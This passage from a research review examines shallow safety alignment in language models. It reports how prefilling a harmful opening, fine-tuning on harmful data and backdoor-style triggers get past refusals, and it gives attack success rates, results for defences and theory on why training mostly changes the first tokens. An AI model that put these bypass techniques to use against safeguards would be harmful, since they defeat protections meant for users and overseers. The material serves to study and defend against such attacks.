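After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests and Gemma to 81.6%. Protecting the opening cut these rates to 4.6% and 1.9%. It also helped against fine-tuning that makes the model comply whenever a request contains a secret trigger. On requests with the trigger, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 90.9% to 10.9%.

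Harmless fine-tuning can also damage safety. Training Llama-2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With protection, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). Protection reduced performance more on school mathematics, where the model got 37.4% of answers right instead of 41.7%.

This is better evidence than the divergence curves because it intervenes on the suspected cause. Keeping the opening mostly intact preserved most of the measured safety, even though training could change the rest of the answer. But these rates come from answers the model began itself. An attacker who supplied the opening would bypass the protected tokens, and training might have made the later ones more dangerous.

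### Longer prefills and newer models

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the prefilling test to 2,500 tokens. Strong models rarely produce long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard sets. Its answers averaged about 3,700 tokens. The researchers then gave other models the first part of each answer and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

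| Length of prefill | Model and requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most models, AdvBench | About 100% |
| 25 tokens | Models including GPT-OSS, AdvBench | Under 10% |
| 100 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4, AdvBench | Under 25% |
| 500 tokens | Gemma-2-9B, four sets | 0% to 1.3% |
| Up to 2,500 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4, four sets | Falls to about 0–15% |

The other families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, showed the same pattern, with refusals close to zero at the greater depths. Refusals collapse early and change little over most of the range up to 2,500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, is the newest Claude model in this test. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the latest Claude models because those models no longer accept prefills.

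Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran a larger and more recent test on open models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models, with five versions of each kind for every request. The 179 requests mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attempt as successful only if two judge models, neither of which saw the prefill, both rated the output as seriously harmful.

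When one harmful answer in 115 attempts counted as a success, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. It was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six large recent models compared. That many attempts would produce some harmful answers even without prefills. When Struppek and colleagues tested the models without them, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so its success rate with prefills is weak evidence of what prefilling does. The better measure is the success rate of the single most effective kind of prefill with five attempts. That rate was over 90% for four of the six recent models, 74% for GLM-4.7, and lower for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

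The content of the prefill made a great difference. Across six recent models, a general promise to help succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average, a promise that named the request for 47.1%, and the most effective kind of prefill for 73.7%. All of these replace the model's usual opening, so if the first few tokens were all that protected these models, the general promise should have worked far more often. Some of the gap may come from prefill length, which Struppek and colleagues leave for later work, but newer models seem to keep some resistance past the opening.

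An attacker can prefill either a reasoning model's chain of thought or its answer. When the prefill went into the reasoning, several models wrote harmful material there and then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which is fair if the attacker can read the reasoning, but the models did return to a refusal. GPT-OSS-120B was much harder to attack through its reasoning, where the standard prefills succeeded for only 25% of requests. They succeeded for at least 99% when placed in the final answer with no reasoning before it. Prefills tailored to the model succeeded for 92.2%, so the reasoning stage gave it some protection but didn't make it safe.

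### What a successful prefill shows

A prefill is text that the model would rarely write by itself. Suppose a chat model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies and continues it 57% of the time. Someone who asks a harmful question without prefilling the answer will get a harmful answer this way about once in 17,500 tries, so shallow protection works nearly as well as deep protection against that person.

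The difference matters when something makes a bad opening more likely. Qi and colleagues point out that one family of attacks adds text to the request to make the model begin by agreeing, and optimises that text for the purpose. One such attack on Llama-2's chat version succeeded for 36.5% of HEx-PHI requests. Another attack, which only varies the sampling settings and samples repeatedly, succeeded for 54.9%. Repeated sampling raises the second figure, but the model wrote every token itself, so the weakness isn't just a reaction to strange inserted text.

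Scoring is a bigger problem for the long-prefill results. A search for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens misses any later refusal, and it counts text that neither refuses nor helps as compliance. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored prefilled answers both by keywords and with a judge model. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the attack success rate was 73.1% by keywords but only 22.9% with the judge model.

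In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) gave a small model harmful requests but forced its answers to begin as if introducing a poem. The model almost never refused, yet none of its answers contained harmful instructions. Counting refusal keywords would have wrongly suggested that safety had failed almost completely.

The near-zero refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues found therefore don't mean that nearly every continuation was harmful. The deepest prefills are also weaker evidence about protection than the shallow ones, because a prefill of 2,500 tokens already contains about two thirds of an average answer in their collection, and a refusal at that point would come too late to withhold much. The basic finding doesn't depend on keywords, however, since Qi and colleagues and Struppek and colleagues both used judge models and found large effects.

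Prefills may also work for a more ordinary reason. Language models continue text, so a harmful beginning makes a harmful continuation likely whether or not the model has had safety training. Kwon tested this by blocking parts of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. In the safety-trained version of the small model, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%.

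Kwon concludes that models follow a prefill mostly through ordinary text continuation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise traces shallow alignment to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. Kwon is a single independent researcher and worked mostly with small models, but the comparison with base models is good. The result counts against the reading that a prefill switches off some special safety mechanism or reveals the model's "real" preferences. It doesn't refute the idea of shallow alignment, because a base model already has a strong tendency to continue the text it is given, and deep safety training would have to overcome that tendency at later positions as well as at the first.

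The doubts so far suggest that prefilling tests make models look worse than they are. The tests may also make some models look better than they are, because some can detect that they didn't write the prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as a choice between independent and blockbuster video games. They found questions on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer.

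When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned its own text. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, the model moved away from the position argued there 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. It also disowned 88% of transcripts that showed an assistant seriously misbehaving. This figure is harder to interpret because the model may disown bad behaviour whoever wrote it, and Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by the model to check this.

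A model that stops a harmful response because the prefilled text doesn't look like its own writing might not stop when it wrote the harmful text itself. For recent models, a good score on a prefilling test may therefore overstate how far their safety extends beyond the first few output tokens. A better test would start from harmful beginnings that the same model produced (on-policy text), but these are hard to collect from a model that almost always refuses.

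### Showing the model how to turn back

Xue and colleagues tried to defend against prefills without any retraining, by placing example conversations in the prompt. In one version, the examples showed an assistant refusing harmful requests outright. In the other, the assistant began by agreeing, then turned with a word such as "however" and refused. The researchers tested nine open models with prefills of six tokens. These are the attack success rates for four of them on AdvBench, according to the judge model:

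| Model | No examples | Plain refusals | "However" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-11B | 94.2% | 63.7% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% |

Plain refusals mostly teach a model how to begin an answer, so they help little once somebody else has written the beginning. The "however" examples show it how to change course partway through. They worked well on most of the models, though hardly at all on Mistral-7B. The researchers hadn't changed any weights, so the models could already change course but gave that continuation too little probability. Shallow alignment therefore describes what a model tends to do after a bad start, and doesn't prove that the model can't do otherwise.

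With the "however" examples in the prompt, most of the models refused many more harmless requests, and larger models were no less prone to this. The protection also weakened when the researchers combined prefilling with other attacks. Someone who runs an open model can delete the examples as easily as they can add a prefill, so the method is more useful as evidence about models than as a defence. Qi and colleagues instead trained the model itself to make a similar turn.

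### Shallow by degrees

The first few tokens matter even in models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model fills in its whole answer over several rounds, and *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that refusal words in such models tend to appear in the early rounds and near the start of the answer. Forcing a refusal or an agreement had the most effect at the start of the answer. But words fixed in an early round also had a substantial effect elsewhere, so the round in which a word is fixed can matter as well as its position.

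Ordinary safety training sometimes affects later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes after training, using the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 when the training examples came in a staged order. If these are natural logarithms, 3.3 means that a typical token became about 27 times less likely. That may not stop a prefilling attack, because the model can still give the same help in different words, but the staged training did make the models more robust to prefills.

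*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but proposes a different design in which the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training then falls mostly across the assessment. It peaks around the decision instead of at the first token, then fades as it does in Llama-2. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so an attacker who could edit it could still make the reply less safe. The advantage is that the model assesses the request before it commits, whereas Llama-2 has to commit in its opening words.

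## Why training leaves later tokens almost unchanged

Developers train models on whole answers, but safety training in Llama-2 and Gemma mostly changed the opening words. There are three proposed explanations. Young argues that later tokens get no training signal once the opening has determined whether the answer is harmful. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues) argues that a model learns little from the later words of a refusal because it could already predict them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal weakens with distance from the start of the answer.

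### When the opening settles the outcome

Young starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning for safety. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

which is the average harm of the model's own answers, weighted by $\lambda$, plus the KL divergence from the base model. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The gradient of the average harm is the direction of adjustment that raises harm fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Young works out how much each position in the answer contributes to that gradient.

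This requires the score function, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is the direction of adjustment that makes a given token likelier. Averaged over all the tokens the model might write at that position, it is zero, because one token can gain only the probability that others lose. Young's first theorem is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big],$$

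where $h_t$ is the chance of a harmful ending after token $t$. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and here it runs over the possible tokens at position $t$ after the same earlier text. If some adjustment favours exactly the tokens that lead to harm, the covariance is large, and training pushes the other way. If every token leads to the same chance of harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

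Take the two openings from the password example: the flat restatement (probability 0.4, chance of harm 0.85) and calling the request worrying (0.6 and 0.10). Suppose a single parameter controls the log-odds of the flat restatement. The score is then 0.6 for the flat restatement and −0.4 for the other opening, so the covariance is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times (-0.4) \times 0.10 = 0.18.$$

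A small increase in the parameter raises the average harm at a rate of 0.18, so training lowers the parameter. If both openings led to a 0.40 chance of harm, the two terms would cancel.

The proof writes final harm as the starting value $h_0$ plus all the jumps in $h$, and the log-probability of an answer as a sum with one term per token. A standard identity for the gradient of an average multiplies final harm by the gradient of the log-probability, which pairs every jump with every token's score (the gradient of that token's term). When the jump comes before the token, the jump is already fixed and the token's score averages to zero. When the jump comes after the token, the jump averages to zero whatever the token was, so only pairs at the same position contribute to the gradient.

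Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm of the whole output. After that point, $h_t$ no longer depends on what the model writes, so it has zero covariance with anything. In a second theorem, Young proves that the first $k$ tokens determine the harm if and only if harm information is zero at every later position. Beyond the horizon, only the KL penalty still acts, and it pulls the model towards the base model. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the training objective rather than a sign that training went badly.

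### Weak signals and where training ends up

In practice the chance of harm may keep changing slightly after the opening, so Young also gives a bound for positions that matter only a little. If $G_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient and $I_t$ its harm information, then

$$\|G_t\|^2 \le I_t \cdot \bar F,$$

where $\bar F$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of the score, a quantity called the Fisher information. The bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the password example the harm information is 0.135 and the Fisher information is 0.24. Their product is 0.0324, which is exactly $0.18^2$, because with two options and one parameter the harm and the score are perfectly correlated. In a real model the gradient can be much smaller than the bound. A position with a hundredth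 of the harm information can contribute at most about a tenth as much gradient.

A gradient describes a single training step. A position with a weak but steady signal might still move a long way from the base model over thousands of steps, and Young's equilibrium theorem addresses this. Close to the base model, the KL penalty behaves like a spring, with an energy that grows as the square of the displacement. The harm gradient pulls with a force of $\lambda G_t$, and training comes to rest where the two balance. Putting that displacement back into the KL divergence and applying the bound gives

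$$D^{(t)}_{\mathrm{KL}} = O(\lambda^2 I_t),$$

so for small $\lambda$ the final change at each position is at most proportional to its harm information. In the password example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergence at the first sentence is about 0.017, and the flat restatement becomes less likely, falling from 0.40 to about 0.31.

This would explain the divergence curve that Qi and colleagues measured, if harm information in those models followed the same curve. But Young's paper is purely mathematical and doesn't measure harm information in any model.

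### Refusals that continue themselves

The prefilled base models showed that a model given the opening of a refusal usually completes it. Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for the data used in safety training, both for refusals and for harmful answers.

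Training has little effect on tokens the model already predicts with near-certainty. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while one with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) multiplies the same kind of term by a factor shared across each pair of answers, so predictable tokens again get only a small push, whether they belong to the refusal or to the harmful answer.

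The main theorem extends this from the first training step to $K$ steps of either method. Each step may slightly weaken the model's certainty at late positions, and the proof tracks the total weakening. If this stays small, late tokens continue to get small gradients, and the model's late predictions finish close to those of the base model. The theorem also requires limits on the learning rate and on how sharply predictions respond to the parameters. The learning-rate limit shrinks as $K$ grows, so the result covers longer training only at lower learning rates.

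The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the actual next token, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and don't treat it as confirmation.

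A late token with a probability of 0.5 still gets a push of 0.5, about half that of a completely unexpected token. A refusal may also have ten times as many late tokens as early ones, so the combined push on the late tokens could easily be larger. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound in the proof is larger than the biggest gradient any token could produce, so it doesn't restrict anything. The theorem is valid, but the measured models are far outside the range where its bound is informative.

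Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because a model has to divide its probability among many wordings with the same meaning. This is a fair point and suggests a better version of their explanation. The base model may be almost certain that a refusal will continue but unsure how to phrase it, so that it mostly learns phrasing from late tokens. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it is about exact tokens. One could test it by resampling from partial refusals and measuring how often the base model continues to refuse, in any wording.

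### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues argue that the structure of training weakens the signal at later positions, for two reasons. Later tokens depend on more context, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention mechanism. Early tokens also affect the prediction of everything after them, so the parameters that shape early positions get gradient from many later terms of the loss.

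These reasons are hard to accept as they stand. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every position passes through the same number of layers, and each token in a training example has its own term in the loss. Base models learn from the same kind of loss and predict late tokens very well, which would be surprising if the signal always faded with position. The evidence from Bach and colleagues also concerns the probabilities of finished models, not gradients during training.

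To find undertrained places, they looked for "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They counted these tokens while Llama-3 models generated answers. For harmful requests with a prefill, there were about 45 per position at the start of the answer and 35 from the fifteenth position onwards. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

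The number of base-favoured tokens is a poor measure of incomplete training. Probabilities add up to 1, so when two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Even a thoroughly retrained model would therefore leave many tokens base-favoured. The number also fell at later positions, even though Bach and colleagues believe training is least complete there. Base-favoured tokens became more frequent after they applied their remedy, which they interpret as a sign that it worked. They also compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with the chat version of the earlier Llama-3, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

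Their interventions are more informative. In the first, they ran both versions of Llama-3.1-8B side by side and lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the models. With four-token prefills, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The KL divergence from the base model had fallen from about 1.8 early in the answer to 0.5 later on; with the intervention, it fell from 10 to 6.

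They then trained similar penalties into four models, along with a target that exaggerated the existing difference between each chat model and its base model. They tested these models on 384 AdvBench requests with longer prefills:

| Model | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

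Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal. Human raters scored harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so confused or partly harmful answers counted as failed attacks. On Llama-2, the remedy Qi and colleagues proposed, training on examples of recovery, did almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.8%.

A remedy can work even if the theory that inspired it is wrong, but the first intervention does show that safety training left some trace in Llama-3.1's probabilities for later tokens, at least just after a short prefill. The intervention mostly amplified differences that already existed between the chat model and the base model, and this was enough to bring back safe answers after a harmful opening.

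### Where the explanations part ways

The explanations apply to different kinds of training, and each gives a different condition for a later token to change.

| Explanation | Training it covers | When a later token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | When the outcome is still open at that point |
| Lyu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on fixed examples | When the base model finds the token hard to predict |
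| Bach and colleagues | All of these methods | Less and less with distance from the start |

Young applies the conclusion to DPO as well. DPO comes from the same objective, but it learns from fixed pairs of answers, whereas the gradient theorem averages over answers sampled from the current model. A DPO pair can include a long harmful answer that the model would almost never write, and training then directly lowers the probability of its later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, staged training made tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers much less likely, which is evidence that this effect can reach well past the opening.

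For supervised fine-tuning, a simpler explanation than any of the three is that the training data has no examples of what to do in the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, but the model was fine-tuned on refusals, which never include that context, however predictable their late words may be.

A good way to separate the explanations would be to train a model on answers that all open with the same neutral paragraph and only then help or refuse. If Young is right, the largest change should come after that paragraph, where the outcome is decided. If the signal fades later in the answer, the model should learn this decision less well than an early one. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the largest change should also come at the refusal, because the base model wouldn't expect it. Developers could separate their account from Young's by varying how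 predictable the rest of the refusal is without changing its effect on harm.

The *ShallowDefend* design, which puts an assessment and a decision before the reply, comes close to such an experiment, and the peak in divergence near the decision fits Young's account. But the researchers measured divergence along an ordinary reply from the original model, with no assessment or decision in it. They matched the decision's position only by counting tokens, so the peak is at best suggestive evidence for Young's account.

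### Openings the model never writes

Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This conclusion is too strong.

The harm horizon depends on what the model samples. Suppose the chat model from earlier, which begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, then reaches a token that is equally likely to turn the answer back or continue the harm. On its own, that token would contribute 0.25 to the gradient, more than the 0.18 from the first sentence of the password example. But the theorem averages over everything the model writes, so the contribution is only 0.000025. The position therefore appears to be beyond the horizon, even though the outcome is still undecided there. A prefilling attack puts the model in exactly this position.

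The theorem about a zero gradient describes a limiting case, and real models are subject to the bound instead. A language model gives every token some probability, as Young notes in an appendix, so it could in principle write any text. An exact horizon after five tokens would therefore require that no possible continuation, however unlikely, could change the harm score. No sensible judge would meet that requirement, since an answer can begin "I cannot" and still end with instructions for a weapon.

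The size of the gradient also doesn't determine the best solution. At a rarely visited point, the KL penalty has the same tiny weight as the harm, so the balance between them is the same as anywhere else. If a model could set its probabilities freely after every piece of text, the minimum of the objective would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda\, \text{Harm}(y)}.$$

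With a yes-or-no harm score, this divides the odds of a harmful ending by $e^\lambda$ after every partial answer that could still end either way. If a base model complies with 68.6% of harmful requests, as Llama-2's did, training that reduces this to 1% must divide the odds by about 216. After a harmful opening from which the base model would comply 95% of the time, the ideal model would comply about 8% of the time. Llama-2's chat version, which had a harmfulness rate near zero on ordinary requests, complied 57% of the time after 40 harmful tokens.

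The ideal solution to the standard objective is therefore deep, as long as the judge counts an answer that turns back as safe. Young's equilibrium theorem doesn't contradict this, because it averages the divergence over text sampled from the trained model. The model could change greatly after rare harmful openings without affecting that average much. The theorem also doesn't directly explain the curve that Qi and colleagues measured, because they followed harmful answers written by another model.

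In practice, the chat model above produces too few harmful openings to learn recovery from. A training run that samples 100,000 answers would include about ten. The model would have produced many more earlier in training, when it still complied often. But the opening carries the most harm information, so the model probably learns to refuse there first and then stops producing the openings from which it could learn to turn back. Young's proposed remedy, a penalty for failing to recover after harmful text, supplies such openings from outside the model's own samples.

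Young points out that a reward model used as the judge may also have its own horizon, because it learns from a limited set of human preferences. If it has learned to recognise refusals by their first sentence, it will give the same score whatever follows, and training on that score can't improve the rest of the response.

### One set of parameters for every position

The equilibrium theorem treats each position as if it had its own parameters. In a real model, the same parameters produce the prediction at every position, so training the first token also changes the fiftieth. In an appendix, Young drops the simplification and finds that the KL divergence can be above zero beyond the horizon. Young calls this late change "incidental" and proves that it is uncorrelated with harm. Young argues that a safety-trained model should therefore be about as likely to recover from a harmful opening as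 its base model.

The proof applies only where the harm is already fixed. There it holds for any change, because the harm is a constant and a constant has no correlation with anything. It doesn't apply to a harmful opening from which the model could still turn back. It also doesn't rule out that a change learned at the first token could make a refusal more likely in the middle of a harmful answer.

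*ShallowDefend* tests this. In one version of the training, the reward depends only on the stated decision, apart from a check that some reply follows. The decision is therefore the horizon for the reward, and the reply after it should get no useful signal. *ShallowDefend* then forces the model to state that it will comply in 104 attack conversations and examines the replies that follow. Before training, the forced statement made replies much less safe. After training, replies to the same test stayed far safer, and in the Llama-3.1-8B version they were about as safe as replies without the forced statement.

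In another test, the researchers forced a refusal decision and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. Training gave Llama considerable protection when the prefill was short, but the protection gradually weakened as the prefill grew. In Qwen3-8B the protection was slight, and with longer prefills the trained model behaved like the starting model. Training on the decision can therefore affect the reply too, but how much depends on the model. Updates to the reply's own tokens may also have contributed, because the main version of the training included them and they average to zero only over many samples. Both starting models had already had some safety training, so the comparison isn't with a true base model.

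Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when they insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and a linear classifier can detect it there. A model that already represents the harm may need only a little training to act on it late in an answer. Young's theorems apply to output probabilities and do not cover methods that work on internal signals.

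### Whether reasoning moves the horizon

Suppose the judge scores only a reasoning model's answer, and the reasoning could lead to either a harmful or a harmless answer. Then information about whether the answer will be harmful should be spread over the reasoning, and training should change more of the reasoning.

*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety using automatically checkable rewards. The trained models had a high KL divergence from the base model throughout the output on safety prompts, but a low one on general prompts. The paper presents this as evidence of deep alignment. Young points out in an appendix that late divergence can also come from shared parameters or a new writing style. Prefilling the reasoning at different depths would test for deep alignment more directly.

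*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied small models that had learned safety reasoning from larger ones. Unsafe answers had a lower average KL divergence from the base model than safe ones, though the difference was noisy. The models may have reverted to their earlier behaviour when they gave unsafe answers. But base models rarely write refusals or discuss policy, so some of the difference may only reflect style. Choosing the most divergent of eight answers cut attack success by between 17% and 32% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about a third. For many of the requests on which a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight samples were safe. Because the models could give either safe or unsafe answers to those requests, further training on their own answers would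 have had examples of both to learn from.

The horizon may not move as far as the length of the reasoning suggests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cut the reasoning of four open models at different points and drew eight final answers from each cut. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the variance between those answers was already below a fifth of its maximum, so later reasoning seldom changed whether the model refused. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, the first 20% is 200 tokens, far more than the five that mattered most in Llama-2. But training still has little information about harm to use in the remaining 800 tokens of reasoning and the whole answer.

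## Where reasoning models decide to comply or refuse

A reasoning model may write a hundred or more sentences before its answer, and whether it complies or refuses could be settled at any of them. To find that point, researchers need a rule for when the outcome counts as settled, and different rules can give very different points.

### The commitment point

The commitment point of a harmful trajectory is the first step after which the chance of a harmful ending, estimated by resampling, stays above a stated threshold. For a trajectory that ends in a refusal, it is the first step after which that chance stays below a low threshold.

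A commitment point is hard to interpret without its threshold, because changing the threshold can move it to a different sentence. In the password example, the chance of harm after each of the five sentences was 0.85, 0.90, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, the commitment point is the first sentence. With a threshold of 0.8, it is the fourth, because the objection about fraud in the third lowers the chance to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.98, it is the fifth, where the answer begins.

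Researchers have used several thresholds for when a model has committed to an answer. Ri and colleagues call an outcome locked when at most 5% or at least 95% of 100 sampled answers are refusals. *Thought Anchors* treats a model as having converged once it gives the same answer in more than 98% of resamples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how much the threshold affects where commitment appears to happen. They gave a small Qwen model simple arithmetic questions and tracked the probability of its eventual yes-or-no verdict as it wrote out its working. They placed commitment where this probability reached 88%, provided the other verdict never became more likely afterwards. On the basic task, this came an average of 17 tokens before the verdict. Raising the threshold to 99.97% reduced the gap to 14 tokens. On a comparison task, where the model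 made more mistakes, the same change reduced the gap from 31 tokens to 21.

Rules also differ in whether they allow the answer to change after the commitment point. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first step at which the model gives the correct answer when told to stop and answer, even if later answers are wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also requires a correct answer at every later check, and finds that commitment is concentrated near the end of the reasoning. On the same trajectory, the stricter rule never places the point earlier than the looser one. It also needs more rollouts. If the true chance of harm is 0.95, ten rollouts will include at least one safe ending 40% of the time, so a rule that requires all ten endings to be harmful will often place the commitment point too late.

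After cutting a chain of reasoning at a given point, some researchers let the model finish reasoning (resampling), while others force it to answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* tried both on mathematics problems. With forced answers, the sentences that did calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, the important sentences were those that made a plan or went back on an earlier step. The results differ because a model may be almost certain to write a necessary calculation later. Forced answers stay wrong until that calculation appears, even though an earlier plan had already made it likely. For a harmful request, a forced answer shows what the model would do if it stopped reasoning at that point, and resampling shows what it would probably do if it continued.

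### Five chains of thought, five answers each

Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested whether the chain of thought affects the outcome. For this experiment, they added 500 borderline prompts to their main set of 1,946 because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set. Each of the four models wrote five separate chains of thought per prompt, then five answers from each finished chain. A judge model scored the resulting answers, up to 25 per prompt, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

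If the prompt alone determined the chance of compliance, five answers written after the same chain would vary as much as five written after different chains. If the chain determines the outcome instead, every answer after one chain might score 0 and every answer after another might score 1. The standard deviation would then be 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each chain. The two groups follow the same prompt and differ only in the chain, so the chain must have caused the difference.

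The averages for the four models were:

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain cut the standard deviation by about half in the two DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Small samples could account for some of this. If a prompt got a fully harmful answer 10% of the time regardless of the chain, the average standard deviation would be about 0.28 over 25 answers but only 0.17 over five, because most groups of five would contain no harmful answer. That is a 38% reduction with no influence from the chain. With all-or-nothing scores, small samples can't produce a reduction of more than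 about 59%, so only GPT-OSS-20B's average reduction is clearly too large to be explained this way.

Individual prompts give better evidence. In every model, some prompts had scores with a standard deviation near 0.5 across all their answers but almost none within each chain. If each answer were a coin flip that ignored the chain, all five answers from one chain would match one time in 16, and this would happen in all five chains for about one prompt in a million. For one request about identity theft, all ten answers from each of the distilled Llama model's five chains got the same score, which was 0 for three chains and 1 for the other two.

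Agreement among all 25 answers to a prompt doesn't show whether the model decided before it began to reason or reached the same conclusion through every chain. The last column of the table shows that GPT-OSS-20B's answer is almost fixed once it has finished reasoning, while the outcome in the other three models is still partly open when the answer begins.

### Sentence by sentence

To find where in the chain the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled chains sentence by sentence, with ten full rollouts from every cut. For each of two models, they used 32 prompts drawn at random from those where the chain clearly determined the outcome. A prompt qualified if the standard deviation was at least 0.43 across all its answers and averaged at most 0.03 within its chains.

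In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation between completions dropped sharply near the start of the chain and stayed low. For many prompts it had almost vanished after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually over the chain.

The selection rule guarantees high variation before the first sentence and almost none after the last, so variation was certain to fall. The experiment shows where it falls on average, but a gradual average can hide sudden changes at different places in different chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues also show some individual chains, for three prompts per model, and those from GPT-OSS-20B mostly change gradually too. However, each value is imprecise because it comes from only ten rollouts per cut. They also plot position as a share of the chain, so a gradual change in a short chain may take only a few sentences.

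### Nearly the same opening, opposite outcomes

The early collapse in the distilled Llama model led Yamaguchi and colleagues to test opening sentences directly. They took openings from the model's own chains, put each one back as a prefill, and drew 15 rollouts. One prompt asked for a lesson in identity theft and the use of stolen cards. The openings appear here in paraphrase, with the average compliance score for each:

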